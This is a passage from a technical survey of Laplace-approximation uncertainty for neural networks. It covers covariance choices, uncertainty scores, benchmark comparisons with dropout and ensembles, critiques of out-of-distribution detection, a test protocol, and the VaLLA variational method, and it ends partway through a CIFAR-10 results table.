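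An example is the network $f(x)=a\max(0,x+1)+b\max(0,x)$, where only $a$ and $b$ are uncertain. Both have a prior variance of 1, the noise variance is 0.01, and there is one training point at $x=-1$ and one at $x=1$. The output is $2a+b$ at $x=1$ but only $a$ at $x=0$. The data determine $2a+b$ quite precisely but leave $a$ fairly uncertain.

| Covariance of $a$ and $b$ | Standard deviation at $x=-1$ | In the gap, $x=0$ | At $x=1$ |
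|---|---|---|---|
| Full (exact posterior) | 0 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Diagonal | 0 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

The diagonal approximation makes the error bar in the gap nine times too narrow, and narrower than the one at the training point. Last-layer Laplace with a diagonal covariance is therefore a poor choice when the training data has gaps. A full covariance avoids this problem, and so does KFAC when it keeps the correlations between the features that enter the last layer.

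Linearised Laplace with a full covariance can do well in gaps between training points. Foong and colleagues trained a network with 50 tanh units on two separate clusters of points from a noisy sine wave. The Laplace error bars widened between the clusters, as did those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that served as the reference. They also ran the test described earlier on real data, leaving out the middle third along one input. On two of the datasets, which cover energy use and naval engines, the trained network alone had an NLL dozens or even hundreds of units worse than linearised Laplace did.

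Dropout, a common alternative, also handles gaps in the training data poorly. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), which tested it on data with five input dimensions, dropout was often more confident between two clusters than at the clusters themselves.

### Choosing a score

To flag inputs, we have to reduce the uncertainty to a single number. In regression, the epistemic variance is the obvious choice. For classifiers there are three common options:

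- Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged class probabilities. It is high whenever the final prediction is unsure, for any reason.
- Mutual information is the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the separate predictions, which is the measure of disagreement introduced in the first section.
- Output variance is the epistemic variance of a logit, before softmax.

These scores can rank the same inputs differently. The table shows three inputs to a two-class classifier, with probabilities and entropies computed by numerical integration.

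| Input | Mean logit | Output variance | Averaged probability | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar but ambiguous image | 0 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.001 |
| Moderately unfamiliar image | 2 | 4 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| Two-weight network at $x=10$ | 20 | 19 | 0.99998 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |

Each score ranks a different input highest. Entropy is highest for the ambiguous image, where the model gives both classes similar probabilities. Mutual information is highest for the moderately unfamiliar image, because plausible weight settings give different predictions for it. Output variance is highest at $x=10$, where the logit has a standard deviation of 4.4 but a mean so high that nearly every draw gives the same class with near certainty. The other two scores don't flag this input.

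At $x=-1$, by contrast, the logit is zero, so the entropy is at its maximum of 0.69, while mutual information and output variance are both zero. Entropy would flag this input, but so would the trained network's own probability of 50%, without Laplace.

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, argue that the best uncertainty score depends on the task. For selective prediction, in which a model declines to answer its most uncertain cases, they prove that the best score is total uncertainty, measured with the same loss as the task. If the aim is to avoid wrong labels, this score is one minus the highest averaged probability. With a random forest (a collection of decision trees) on a forest-cover dataset, it gave an average error of 0.204 over all rejection levels, compared with 0.276 for mutual information.

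Mutual information worked best for unfamiliar inputs in the published comparison, but that comparison covers only three measures of epistemic uncertainty and omits predictive entropy and output variance. A reasonable default is to use the highest averaged probability to catch errors on familiar data, mutual information to catch unfamiliar inputs, and output variance to check cases like $x=10$.

Users also can't tell from a wide error bar whether to collect more examples or cleaner labels. *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (Nodet and George, 2026) addresses this for regression with two linearised estimates. The first assumes the same noise everywhere. The second uses the error on each training point, corrected for that point's own influence on the fit, so it is larger where the training labels are noisy. On California house prices, the first estimate was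 high in districts far from the training data, and the second was high in districts with noisier prices.

These estimates measure how much predictions would vary across training sets, which differs from their variance under a Bayesian posterior. In a direction that no training example constrains, the first formula gives zero variance, while Laplace keeps the full prior variance. For an output equal to $v-w$ in the two-weight network, the first formula gives a variance of 0 and Laplace gives 2. The first formula is therefore a poor substitute for Laplace on inputs whose predictions depend on such directions.

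### Independent tests

Hofman and colleagues also compared Laplace with an ensemble of five networks and with dropout. They trained ResNet-18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10. For Laplace, they used the default settings of the `laplace` library, which are last-layer uncertainty with KFAC. They applied dropout only to the layer before the output. The unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 other classes), Places365 (scenes) and SVHN (house numbers). The table gives the OOD AUROC for mutual information, with the standard deviation over three runs.

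| Unfamiliar images | Dropout | Laplace | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.829 ± 0.000 | 0.845 ± 0.002 | 0.860 ± 0.001 |
| Places365 | 0.837 ± 0.001 | 0.863 ± 0.003 | 0.856 ± 0.002 |
| SVHN | 0.835 ± 0.000 | 0.865 ± 0.005 | 0.872 ± 0.005 |

Laplace beat dropout on all three datasets and came close to the ensemble, which took five times as much training. The ensemble had a clear lead on CIFAR-100, whose images most resemble the training data. Its lead on SVHN was small enough to be due to chance.

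They also tested pretrained networks, without an ensemble. For an ImageNet classifier, Laplace reached 0.994 on house numbers but only 0.789 on ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen because they fool ImageNet classifiers. Dropout scored 0.969 and 0.711. The Laplace and dropout runs reused the same pretrained network with different test images, so the small standard deviations don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

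This study's main weakness is that it did not test the plain network's softmax confidence, so it cannot show whether applying Laplace to that network was an improvement. The 2020 test by Immer and colleagues did make this comparison and found an improvement, but on a much smaller and less accurate network.

Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, used artificial data with known class probabilities. Each point had two coordinates, and most points lay within a distance of 20 to 30 from the centre. The unfamiliar points were at distances of 80 to 120 and 700 to 1,000. The researchers compared four neural methods, including ensembles and dropout, with a Gaussian process and a Dirichlet process mixture, which models how the data themselves are distributed. The latter two models are non-parametric, meaning their complexity can grow with the data.

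All six methods were reasonably well calibrated on familiar data. On the unfamiliar points, the ReLU networks mostly gave one class a probability near 1 with almost no uncertainty, while the Gaussian process gave a probability of about 0.5 with high uncertainty. A search over network sizes and training settings found some networks with less extreme probabilities, but these also fit the familiar data poorly. Replacing ReLU with tanh sometimes helped.

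The non-parametric models also had failures. The mixture's probabilities for unfamiliar points rose towards 1 as the training set grew. When both classes had identical distributions, the Gaussian process predicted a probability of 0.5 everywhere with almost no uncertainty.

Grefsrud and colleagues measured uncertainty by the standard deviation of the class probability. They did not test Laplace, but we can calculate this measure for linearised Laplace on the two-weight network. Far from the data it tends to 0.0015, out of a possible maximum of 0.5. By this measure, linearised Laplace would look almost as certain as the ReLU networks in the study.

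The least favourable result comes from *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection*, which tested CenterPoint, a detector that draws three-dimensional boxes around objects in laser scans of traffic. The researchers, from Huawei, compared linearised Laplace, dropout and their own faster approximation of linearised Laplace. They counted a box as uncertain if its uncertainty was above average, and as inaccurate if its error was above average. The share of accurate boxes in the table is approximate because it is calculated from other figures in the paper.

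| Method | Inaccurate boxes flagged | Accurate boxes flagged | Time per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 10% | 6% | 0.5 s |
| Linearised Laplace | 10% | 31% | 10.6 s |
| The new approximation | 40% | 37% | 0.5 s |

Linearised Laplace flagged accurate boxes three times as often as inaccurate ones. The new method flagged far more inaccurate boxes, but it flagged accurate boxes almost as often, so its flags do little to separate the two at this threshold. The share of inaccurate boxes it flagged also fell from 40% to 1% when the researchers changed the step size used to estimate derivatives from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-3}$.

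They attribute the better result at $10^{-7}$ to a more accurate derivative. Rounding error could also explain it, because single-precision arithmetic keeps only about seven significant digits. A more accurate derivative should bring the results closer to those of linearised Laplace, but 40% is much further from linearised Laplace's 10% than 1% is. Linearised Laplace takes a long time to run because it needs about 876 backward passes per scan, one for each of the nine numbers in an average of 97 boxes.

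In Bayesian optimisation, a model's error bars guide the search for the best input to a function that takes a lot of time or money to evaluate. Older tests of Laplace on this task had mixed results. In *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization*, Kristiadi, Immer and colleagues (2023) started each search with 20 random points. Linearised Laplace matched or beat a standard Gaussian process on two test functions with two inputs each. On a search among 784-pixel images, the Gaussian process did no better than random guessing, while Laplace found good images within a few steps.

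All these searches kept the inputs within fixed limits. Without limits, a search using a ReLU network can move further and further from the data. A common rule picks the input with the highest value of the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. In the two-weight network with a multiple of 1, this value is $2x+0.44x=2.44x$, so the rule always picks the largest $x$ available. The paper recommends setting limits on the inputs and spreading the initial points evenly within them. This stops the search from moving away indefinitely, but the network's extrapolation remains just as unreliable.

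### Do these detectors answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that no uncertainty score from an ordinary classifier can reliably detect unfamiliar inputs. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns whatever features separate the two. If an image of an aeroplane has the features that the network associates with dogs, the network will confidently classify it as a dog. The score measures how unsure the network is between cat and dog, so it can't reliably show whether the image contains either animal.

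A classifier's uncertainty about the label doesn't reliably show whether an image is unfamiliar. Some ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so the classifier is rightly unsure how to label them even though they are familiar. When Li and colleagues used uncertainty to separate these photographs from unfamiliar ones, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Striped textures, which were unfamiliar, got the same uncertainty as ordinary ImageNet photographs. Li and colleagues also tested 14 ImageNet models at thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. With scores based on the logits, the models also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

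Suppose a system with those error rates receives 9,900 familiar images and 100 unfamiliar ones. It wrongly flags 495 familiar images, correctly flags 40 unfamiliar ones and misses the other 60.

They argue against epistemic uncertainty because it vanishes as the amount of familiar data grows without limit and the posterior shrinks to a point, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. To show this, they fitted last-layer Laplace to a classifier of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, using features from a ResNet-18. With more training data, the Laplace model got worse at detecting unfamiliar images, and its performance approached that of the plain network.

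A posterior over all the weights, however, need not shrink to a point. In the two-weight network, the variance of $v-w$ stays at 2 however many points we add at positive inputs, so an unfamiliar input whose output depended on $v-w$ would keep its wide error bar. The experiment by Li and colleagues used only the last layer with fixed features, where familiar data can eventually constrain every weight that matters. But even a posterior over all the weights would not give the aeroplane a wide error bar if it activates the same features as a dog, because its output then depends on the same weights as the dog's, which the data do constrain.

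The stronger reply is that users need a warning when a prediction is likely to be wrong. A hospital may not care whether a scan came from a new machine if the network still reads it correctly. Li and colleagues themselves note that many applications should tolerate mild changes instead of flagging them. Their tests of outlier exposure, which trains a network to be unsure on examples of unfamiliar data, show why detecting unfamiliar inputs should not be confused with detecting likely errors. The method improved detection on most of the benchmarks with new classes, but accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10%.

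In response to the critique, Hofman and colleagues limit their claim about mutual information's success to the kinds of unfamiliar images in their benchmarks, and do not expect it to perform best everywhere.

The critique is therefore convincing against using Laplace to detect unfamiliar inputs in general. It is weaker against using Laplace to identify predictions that the training data do not settle, provided that tests on realistic errors show that Laplace can identify them. An application that must detect unfamiliar inputs needs a separate detector, but the alternatives have limits too. Li and colleagues found that adding an "anything else" class works only when its training examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs that arrive later. Models of the data distribution were not reliable either, and some that fitted the familiar data better were worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

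### A test protocol

Many papers test detection of unfamiliar inputs with a single pair of datasets, such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN. In *VOLTA*, Ray and Srivastava (2026) criticise this practice and use a broader design that transfers well to Laplace, although they did not test a Laplace method. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and used CIFAR-100, SVHN and random noise as unfamiliar data. They also tested the classifiers on CIFAR-10-C, which contains corrupted CIFAR-10 images. They ran each method with three random seeds.

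For a Laplace estimate, a test along these lines could proceed as follows:

1. Decide what the error bar is for, and choose the score before looking at any test results. Report the plain network's confidence with the same metrics.
2. Set aside validation data for tuning. Keep the unfamiliar test sets out of this step, because a prior variance tuned on them will look better than it is.
3. Measure accuracy, NLL and ECE on familiar test data.
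4. Test near and far unfamiliar data separately. For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 is near and house numbers are far. In regression, leave out a middle range of each input in turn, as Foong and colleagues did, and also test beyond the edges of the data.
5. Test corrupted data at several levels of severity. The labels are still valid, so measure accuracy and NLL and check that uncertainty rises as accuracy falls. A blurred image that the network classifies correctly is not a detection failure.
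6. Count confident errors directly. For example, report how many wrong predictions have a confidence above 99%, and how many of them the uncertainty score flags when it may flag 5% of familiar inputs.
7. Compare with temperature scaling and with an ensemble of about five networks. Give every method the same validation data and the same number of tuning trials, and report training and prediction time separately.
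8. Repeat the whole process with several seeds, including the training of the network.

Equal tuning matters because tuning can change how the methods rank. Ray and Srivastava's own method, VOLTA, had an ECE of 0.010, compared with 0.044 to 0.102 for the baselines, but VOLTA includes temperature scaling. A fairer comparison would apply the same recalibration to every method that can use it.

Running more seeds lets a test detect smaller differences between methods. If two methods have the same standard deviation across seeds, and each is run with three seeds, their averages must differ by about 2.3 standard deviations to be significant in a standard t-test at the 5% level. With five seeds each, the required difference is about 1.5 standard deviations, and with ten it is about 0.9. In Hofman and colleagues' experiment on house-number images, the ensemble led Laplace by 0.007 and the standard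 deviation was 0.005, so the lead was 1.4 standard deviations. Even five seeds would probably not have been enough to settle which method was better.

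## Approximating linearised Laplace variationally

The Gaussian process form of linearised Laplace requires inverting a matrix with one row per output for each training point. With 50,000 training images and ten classes, that matrix has 500,000 rows and takes up a terabyte of memory. A sparse Gaussian process avoids this matrix by summarising the training set with a small number of inducing points.

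*Variational Linearized Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Ortega, Rodriguez Santana and Hernández-Lobato, 2024) applied this idea to linearised Laplace. Its method, VaLLA, approximates the error bars and leaves the trained network's predictions unchanged. VaLLA is variational only in how it fits this approximation, since the network itself is trained in the ordinary way.

### Why an ordinary sparse process changes the predictions

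A sparse process stores a Gaussian over the function's values $f(Z)$ at $M$ inputs $Z$, called inducing points, and uses the kernel to infer the function everywhere else. Variational inference chooses this Gaussian, and usually the inducing points too, by maximising the ELBO. For $N$ training points and one output, this takes about $NM^2+M^3$ operations instead of $N^3$. With 50,000 training points and 100 inducing points, that is about $5\times10^8$ operations instead of $10^{14}$.

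The predictive mean of such a process is a weighted sum of $M$ kernel functions, one per inducing point:

$$m(x)=\kappa(x,Z)\,a.$$

The weights $a$ come from fitting the data again with a zero prior mean, so the fitted function generally differs from the trained network. In the two-weight example, the network has a slope of 2, while a sparse process with the same kernel and one inducing point at $z=1$ has a slope of $5\times2.2/(1/4+5)\approx2.10$. The difference is small because a single kernel function can represent any straight line through the origin. A sum of 100 kernel functions may be a poor substitute for a deep image classifier, in which case adding error bars this way would make the classifier less accurate.

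VaLLA avoids this by using separate inducing points for the mean and the covariance, an approach Cheng and Boots introduced for Gaussian processes in 2017. The mean can then have as many inducing points as it needs to reproduce the network, while the covariance has only a few. Because suitable inducing points for the mean exist, VaLLA can use the network's own output as the mean without having to find them.

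*Post-hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Bayesian Deep Learning* proves that they exist if the network belongs to the kernel's function space, the set of functions that sums of kernel functions can approximate as closely as we like. It states that whether this condition holds in general is unknown. If it fails, VaLLA assumes that the space contains a close approximation to the network.

For most networks, however, the assumption is easy to check. The function space of the tangent kernel contains every function of the form $J(x)c$, where $c$ is a fixed vector with one entry per weight. If the last layer is linear, its part of the Jacobian consists of the features that enter that layer, plus a constant for the bias. Setting the last-layer entries of $c$ to their trained values and the rest to zero reproduces the network exactly. In the example, the last-layer weight is $v=\sqrt2$ and its Jacobian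 entry is $\sqrt2\,x$, which gives $2x$. This argument works only if the last-layer weights are among the uncertain weights, and it does not apply to other kernels.

### The covariance

With the mean fixed, only the covariance remains to be approximated. VaLLA uses

$$K_{\text{VaLLA}}(x,x')=\kappa(x,x')-\kappa(x,Z)\left(A^{-1}+\kappa(Z,Z)\right)^{-1}\kappa(Z,x').$$

This is the exact formula for linearised Laplace with the training inputs $X$ replaced by the inducing points $Z$, and the loss curvatures $\Lambda$ replaced by an $M\times M$ matrix $A$. We can think of the inducing points as imaginary training inputs and of $A$ as the precision of imaginary observations at those points. If $A$ is zero, the observations carry no information and the error bar keeps its prior width, and as $A$ grows, the error bar shrinks.

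For regression with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the ELBO has its maximum at

$$A=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\kappa(Z,Z)^{-1}\kappa(Z,X)\,\kappa(X,Z)\,\kappa(Z,Z)^{-1}.$$

In the two-weight example, the kernel is $4xx'$ for positive inputs. With one inducing point at $z=1$, we have $\kappa(z,z)=4$, and the kernel values between $z$ and the two training points are 4 and 8. So

$$A=\frac{4^2+8^2}{4^2}=5,\qquad K_{\text{VaLLA}}(x,x)=4x^2-\frac{(4x)^2}{1/5+4}=\frac{4x^2}{21}.$$

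This is the same variance as full linearised Laplace gives. One imaginary observation at $x=1$ with a precision of 5 replaces the two real observations at $x=1$ and $x=2$, which have a precision of 1 each. The real observation at $x=2$ counts four times as much as the one at $x=1$, because an error in the slope has twice the effect there and the effect is squared.

We can also read VaLLA as an approximation of the curvature matrix. In weight space, its precision matrix is

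$$\frac{1}{\sigma_0^2}I+J(Z)^\top A\,J(Z),$$

where $\sigma_0^2$ is the prior variance. In the example, $J(1)=[\sqrt2,\sqrt2]$ and $A=5$, so the second term adds 10 to every entry, exactly as the GGN does.

One inducing point is enough here because all positive inputs are perfectly correlated, but its position still matters. At $z=-1$ the Jacobian is zero, so the imaginary observation would leave the variance at $4x^2$. In a larger network, any direction that the inducing points do not cover keeps its full prior variance, whereas ELLA gives no variance to the directions it discards. VaLLA's error bars therefore tend to be too wide when there are too few inducing points.

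They can also be too narrow in places. Suppose the Jacobian of a network with two weights is $[1,1]$ at its only training point and $[1,0]$ at the inducing point, with a prior variance and a noise variance of 1. The exact variance is 0.67 at both points. VaLLA gives 1.5 at the training point but 0.5 at the inducing point, because it treats the training observation as if it had been made at the inducing point. Moving the inducing point to the training point would remove both errors. VaLLA starts its inducing points at the K-means cluster centres of the data and adjusts their positions during optimisation.

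If every training point is an inducing point, the optimal $A$ is $I/\sigma^2$ and the formula is exactly that of linearised Laplace. Adding inducing points therefore brings VaLLA closer to linearised Laplace, but not to the network's true posterior. VaLLA shares linearised Laplace's zero variance at $x=-1$, confident extrapolation and dependence on the prior variance. If VaLLA predicts better than linearised Laplace, the improvement must come from something other than the accuracy of the approximation, such as a different prior variance or objective.

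### Why the prior variance collapses

A Gaussian process normally tunes its prior variance by maximising the ELBO. With a fixed mean this fails. For regression, the expected fit to the data is

$$\sum_{n=1}^N\left[-\frac12\ln(2\pi\sigma^2)-\frac{(y_n-f(x_n))^2}{2\sigma^2}-\frac{K_{\text{VaLLA}}(x_n,x_n)}{2\sigma^2}\right].$$

The residuals $y_n-f(x_n)$ are constant because the network no longer changes. The prior variance affects only the last term, which is largest when the predictive variance is zero. The part of the KL divergence that depends on the covariance is smallest there too, so both parts of the objective push the prior variance to zero.

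Let $s$ be the prior variance in the two-weight example. The optimal $A$ is 5 for every $s$, and the ELBO terms that depend on $s$ add up to $-\tfrac12\ln(1+20s)$. This sum is −1.52 at $s=1$, −0.09 at $s=0.01$ and 0 at $s=0$, where it is largest, so choosing $s$ by maximising the ELBO would remove the error bars.

The Laplace marginal likelihood contains the same term, but its penalty on the size of the weights, $-\|\theta^*\|^2/2s$, keeps the prior variance from collapsing. The full KL divergence has a matching term for the mean, $\tfrac12a^\top\kappa(Z_\alpha,Z_\alpha)\,a$, where $Z_\alpha$ are the inducing points of the mean. VaLLA treats $a$ and $Z_\alpha$ as constants and never computes them. But when the prior variance shrinks, the kernel functions shrink too, so $a$ would have to grow to keep the network's predictions the same.

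In the example, this missing term equals $1/(2s)$, so the objective becomes $-1/(2s)-\tfrac12\ln(1+20s)$, which has its maximum at $s\approx1.05$. The collapse therefore happens because the objective omits the penalty on the mean, and fixing the mean does not make it inevitable. For a large network, finding the smallest such penalty is much harder because it requires solving a least-squares problem over all the weights.

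### The replacement objective

Ortega and colleagues instead change the data term. The ELBO averages the log-likelihood over the approximate posterior $Q$. Their objective takes the average first and the logarithm afterwards:

$$\sum_{n=1}^N\ln\mathbb E_Q\left[p(y_n\mid f(x_n))\right]-\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P),$$

where $P$ is the prior process. It belongs to a family based on α-divergences, alternatives to the KL divergence with a parameter $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The ELBO is the limit as $\alpha$ approaches 0, and this version has $\alpha=1$.

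The change gives variance a possible benefit. In regression, the expectation is a Gaussian density whose variance is the noise plus the epistemic variance. If $r$ is the residual at a training point and $k$ the epistemic variance there, the data term is

$$-\frac12\ln\left(2\pi(\sigma^2+k)\right)-\frac{r^2}{2(\sigma^2+k)},$$

and its slope at $k=0$ is

$$\frac{r^2-\sigma^2}{2\sigma^4}.$$

Adding variance improves the fit only where the squared residual $r^2$ exceeds the noise variance $\sigma^2$. The best variance for a single point is then $k=r^2-\sigma^2$.

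Maximising the new objective also drives the two-weight network's prior variance to zero. The network has squared residuals of 0.04 and 0.16 and a noise variance of 1. As the prior variance increases from zero, the variances at the two training points grow in the ratio 4 to 16. The objective rises only if the noise variance is below the average of the squared residuals weighted in that ratio, which is $(4\times0.04+16\times0.16)/20=0.136$.

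The table compares the objectives on this example, with the trained weights held fixed.

| Objective | Noise variance | Prior variance | $A$ | Variance of the output | Variance of $v-w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELBO, fixed prior | 1 | 1 | 5 | $0.190x^2$ | 2 |
| Replacement, fixed prior | 1 | 1 | 2.05 | $0.434x^2$ | 2 |
| ELBO, tuned prior | 1 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Replacement, tuned prior | 1 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
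| Replacement, tuned prior | 0.01 | 0.0086 | 0 | $0.034x^2$ | 0.017 |

The first two rows show that the equivalence with linearised Laplace depends on the objective. With the prior variance fixed at 1, training with the replacement objective extracts less information from the data, and the variance is more than twice that of linearised Laplace. Using both training points as inducing points would not change this. Tuning the prior variance has the opposite effect. In a one-dimensional test in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Bayesian Deep Learning*, VaLLA with a tuned prior tended to give narrower error bars than linearised Laplace.

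### Does the result still measure lack of data?

In the last row of the table, $A$ is zero, so the imaginary observation carries no information. A small prior variance can produce the required variance at both training points without a KL penalty, while reducing a larger prior variance through $A$ adds one. The optimum therefore matches the error bars to the training errors by shrinking the prior variance.

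As a result, adding 100 times as many training points with the same inputs and residuals leaves the optimum of the replacement objective unchanged. Uncertainty from lack of data should shrink as data is added, and under linearised Laplace with a fixed prior, the error bar on the output does become about ten times narrower.

The variance of $v-w$ has a similar problem. Doubling the training residuals more than quadruples it, from 0.017 to 0.077, even though the data contain no information about $v-w$. Using the marginal likelihood would instead set this variance from the size of the trained weights.

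Residuals can be large because the labels are noisier than the model assumes, the network is too simple, or training stopped early. But the objective treats any squared error above $\sigma^2$ as epistemic uncertainty. If we also optimise the noise variance, the optimum in the example is zero noise and a prior variance of 0.01, which attributes the whole training error to lack of data.

A larger network is a less extreme case because its kernel has many directions. A single prior variance usually cannot match the errors at all training points, so $A$ need not be zero, and the variance can still fall near the data and rise away from them. The inducing points and the kernel then determine where the error bars are wide, while the training errors largely determine how wide they are. These error bars can give a good NLL on familiar data, because NLL improves when the variance matches the size of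 the errors. A good NLL is therefore weak evidence that VaLLA has measured the uncertainty that remains after seeing the data.

Classification has no residual variance, but we can derive a similar condition for two classes. If the network gives the true label a probability $p$, a small logit variance $k$ changes the data term by approximately

$$\frac{k}{2}(1-p)(1-2p).$$

This is positive only when $p$ is below one half, meaning the network has misclassified the training example. The factor multiplying $k$ is 0.24 at $p=0.2$ and −0.0049 at $p=0.99$, so one such mistake outweighs almost 50 confident correct answers. If a network classifies its whole training set correctly, the data term does not favour a prior variance above zero.

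### Early stopping

*Post-hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Bayesian Deep Learning* reports that the replacement objective can overfit the training data, and recommends stopping the optimisation when performance on a validation set no longer improves. In another one-dimensional test, early stopping kept the predictive variances from becoming too small.

Early stopping makes the method usable, but the resulting error bars are not the optimum of the stated objective. They can depend on the initial prior variance, the learning rate and the validation data, so anyone reproducing a result needs all three. As we saw when setting the prior variance, we also can't learn much from validation data about directions such as $v-w$.

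A simple check is to run VaLLA from several initial prior variances and compare the error bars on unfamiliar inputs. If the error bars differ greatly while the validation scores agree, the data have not determined their scale. Another option is to fix the prior variance in advance and tune only $A$ and the inducing points, ideally with the ELBO if the aim is to reproduce linearised Laplace.

### What VaLLA costs

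The objective is a sum over training examples, so we can estimate it from a small random batch $\mathcal B$:

$$\frac{N}{|\mathcal B|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal B}\ln\mathbb E_Q\left[p(y_b\mid f(x_b))\right]-\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P).$$

In regression the expectation has a closed form. For classifiers, VaLLA uses one of the softmax approximations described earlier.

The amount of computation per step does not depend on the size of the training set. Inverting a matrix for 100 inducing points takes about a million operations, whether there are 3,000 or 3 million training examples. On a dataset of 3 million taxi trips, one run stopped after 5,000 steps of 100 examples each, the equivalent of a sixth of the dataset. The advantage is smaller on small datasets. With 50,000 images, the maximum of 40,000 steps amounts to 80 passes through the data, although early stopping can shorten this.

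The number of inducing points, $M$, has to stay small because the inversion takes about $M^3$ operations at every step. With 10,000 inducing points, the inversion alone would take about $10^{12}$ operations per step.

Computing the kernel is a more serious bottleneck. Each step needs kernel values between the batch and the inducing points, and the simplest way to get them is to store all the Jacobians. These take up 8 gigabytes for 100 inducing points, a batch of 100, ten classes and a million weights, and would take up 20 terabytes for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Moving the inducing points also requires derivatives of the kernel with respect to their positions. *Post-hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Bayesian Deep Learning* concludes that this approach is infeasible for problems as large as ImageNet.

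In a fully connected network, we can avoid storing the Jacobians by adding up the kernel one layer at a time. The derivative of an output with respect to a weight is the activation entering that weight times the derivative of the output with respect to the unit that the weight feeds. For one output, a layer's contribution to the kernel is therefore

$$\sigma_0^2\,(h^\top h')(d^\top d'),$$

where $h$ and $h'$ are the layer's input activations for the two inputs, and $d$ and $d'$ are the derivatives with respect to its units. In the two-weight network, the first layer contributes $xx'\cdot v^2=2xx'$ and the second contributes $w^2xx'=2xx'$, which add up to the kernel $4xx'$. A layer with 200 inputs and 200 units has 40,000 weights, but this calculation needs only two inner products of length 200. Other types of layer need their own formulas, which makes the shortcut hard to apply to large,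 complex architectures.

VaLLA also has to differentiate the network at prediction time, because it needs kernel values between each test input and the inducing points, and between the test input and itself.

### Doing without the second optimisation

Scannell, Mereu and colleagues (2024), in *Function-space Parameterization of Neural Networks for Sequential Learning*, argue that a sparse process doesn't need a second round of optimisation. Their method, SFR, picks inducing points from the training inputs and makes one pass through the data to compute

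$$B=\sum_{n=1}^N\kappa(Z,x_n)\,\Lambda_n\,\kappa(x_n,Z).$$

The predictive variance is then

$$\kappa(x,x)-\kappa(x,Z)\left[\kappa(Z,Z)^{-1}-\left(\kappa(Z,Z)+B\right)^{-1}\right]\kappa(Z,x).$$

In the two-weight example, setting $z=1$ gives $B=4^2+8^2=80$ and again a variance of $4x^2/21$. For regression with the same kernel, noise and inducing points, this variance always equals the one VaLLA obtains from the optimal $A$. A second optimisation is therefore useful only for moving the inducing points, tuning the prior variance or avoiding a full pass through the data. Ortega's thesis claims that avoiding the full pass is VaLLA's advantage over SFR, but this depends on stopping the optimisation early.

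The two methods differ more in their means. SFR starts from a zero-mean process and computes its own mean from the network's residuals, so it can absorb new data without retraining. VaLLA can't update its predictions this way because its mean is the network itself. However, SFR can change the network's existing predictions because it approximates the network by $J(x)\theta^*$, dropping the constant term of the linear expansion. In the two-weight network, this doubles the mean from $2x$ to $4x$. The effect may be smaller in other networks, and in an illustration by Scannell and colleagues, SFR reproduced the mean of a small regression network. Even when SFR is used only to add error bars, its accuracy is still worth checking against the original network's.

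### Learning the kernel to avoid Jacobians

*Scalable Linearized Laplace Approximation via Surrogate Neural Kernel* (Ortega, Rodríguez-Santana and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) addresses the Jacobian bottleneck by training a second network to map each input to a short feature vector $\phi(x)$, so that the inner product $\phi(x)^\top\phi(x')$ approximates the tangent kernel. After training, evaluating the approximate kernel requires only this second network.

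Like ELLA at prediction time, training needs only products of the Jacobian with vectors. Such products contain enough information to recover the kernel. If the entries of a random vector $\rho$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, then

$$\mathbb E\left[J(x)\rho\,\left(J(x')\rho\right)^\top\right]=J(x)J(x')^\top.$$

In the two-weight network, $J(x)\rho=\sqrt2\,x(\rho_1+\rho_2)$. The average of $(\rho_1+\rho_2)^2$ is 2, so the average product is $4xx'$, which is the kernel.

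An earlier method, *NeuralEF* (2022), also used neural networks to approximate the tangent kernel for linearised Laplace. Its training kernel matrix had 500,000 rows, and training took half a day.

The 2026 method was calibrated as well as or better than existing approximations of linearised Laplace. Biasing the learned kernel away from the tangent kernel significantly improved the detection of unfamiliar inputs. This suggests that the tangent kernel itself limits detection, and that approximating it more accurately would not remove the limit.

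## What VaLLA changed in experiments

In 2024, Ortega and colleagues tested VaLLA on three large regression datasets and three image datasets. The networks were small for the time, and the largest, a ResNet-56, has 855,770 weights. *Post-hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Bayesian Deep Learning* reprints the results with more detail on how each method was tuned.

Another group has since run many of the same tests. Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, used VaLLA as a baseline for their own method, which places uncertainty on the outputs of hidden units instead of on the weights. (This is a different paper from *σTransfer*.)

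### Image classification on CIFAR-10

The table shows both sets of results for the same downloaded ResNet-56. Every row except the first shows a method that adds uncertainty estimates to that network. "Sampled LLA" draws samples from the linear model by optimisation, so it differs from the sampled Laplace method that underfits. The mean-field method starts from the trained weights, so its result provides little evidence about variational training from scratch. SNGP replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process. The last column shows how well each method's uncertainty separates CIFAR-10 photographs from images of house numbers.

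| Method | Accuracy, 2024 | ECE, 2024 | NLL, 2024 | NLL, 2026 | OOD AUROC, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network alone | 94.4% | 0.037 | 0.252 | 0.252 | 0.924 |
| Last-layer LLA | 94.4% | 0.022 | 0.213 | 0.213 | 0.934 |
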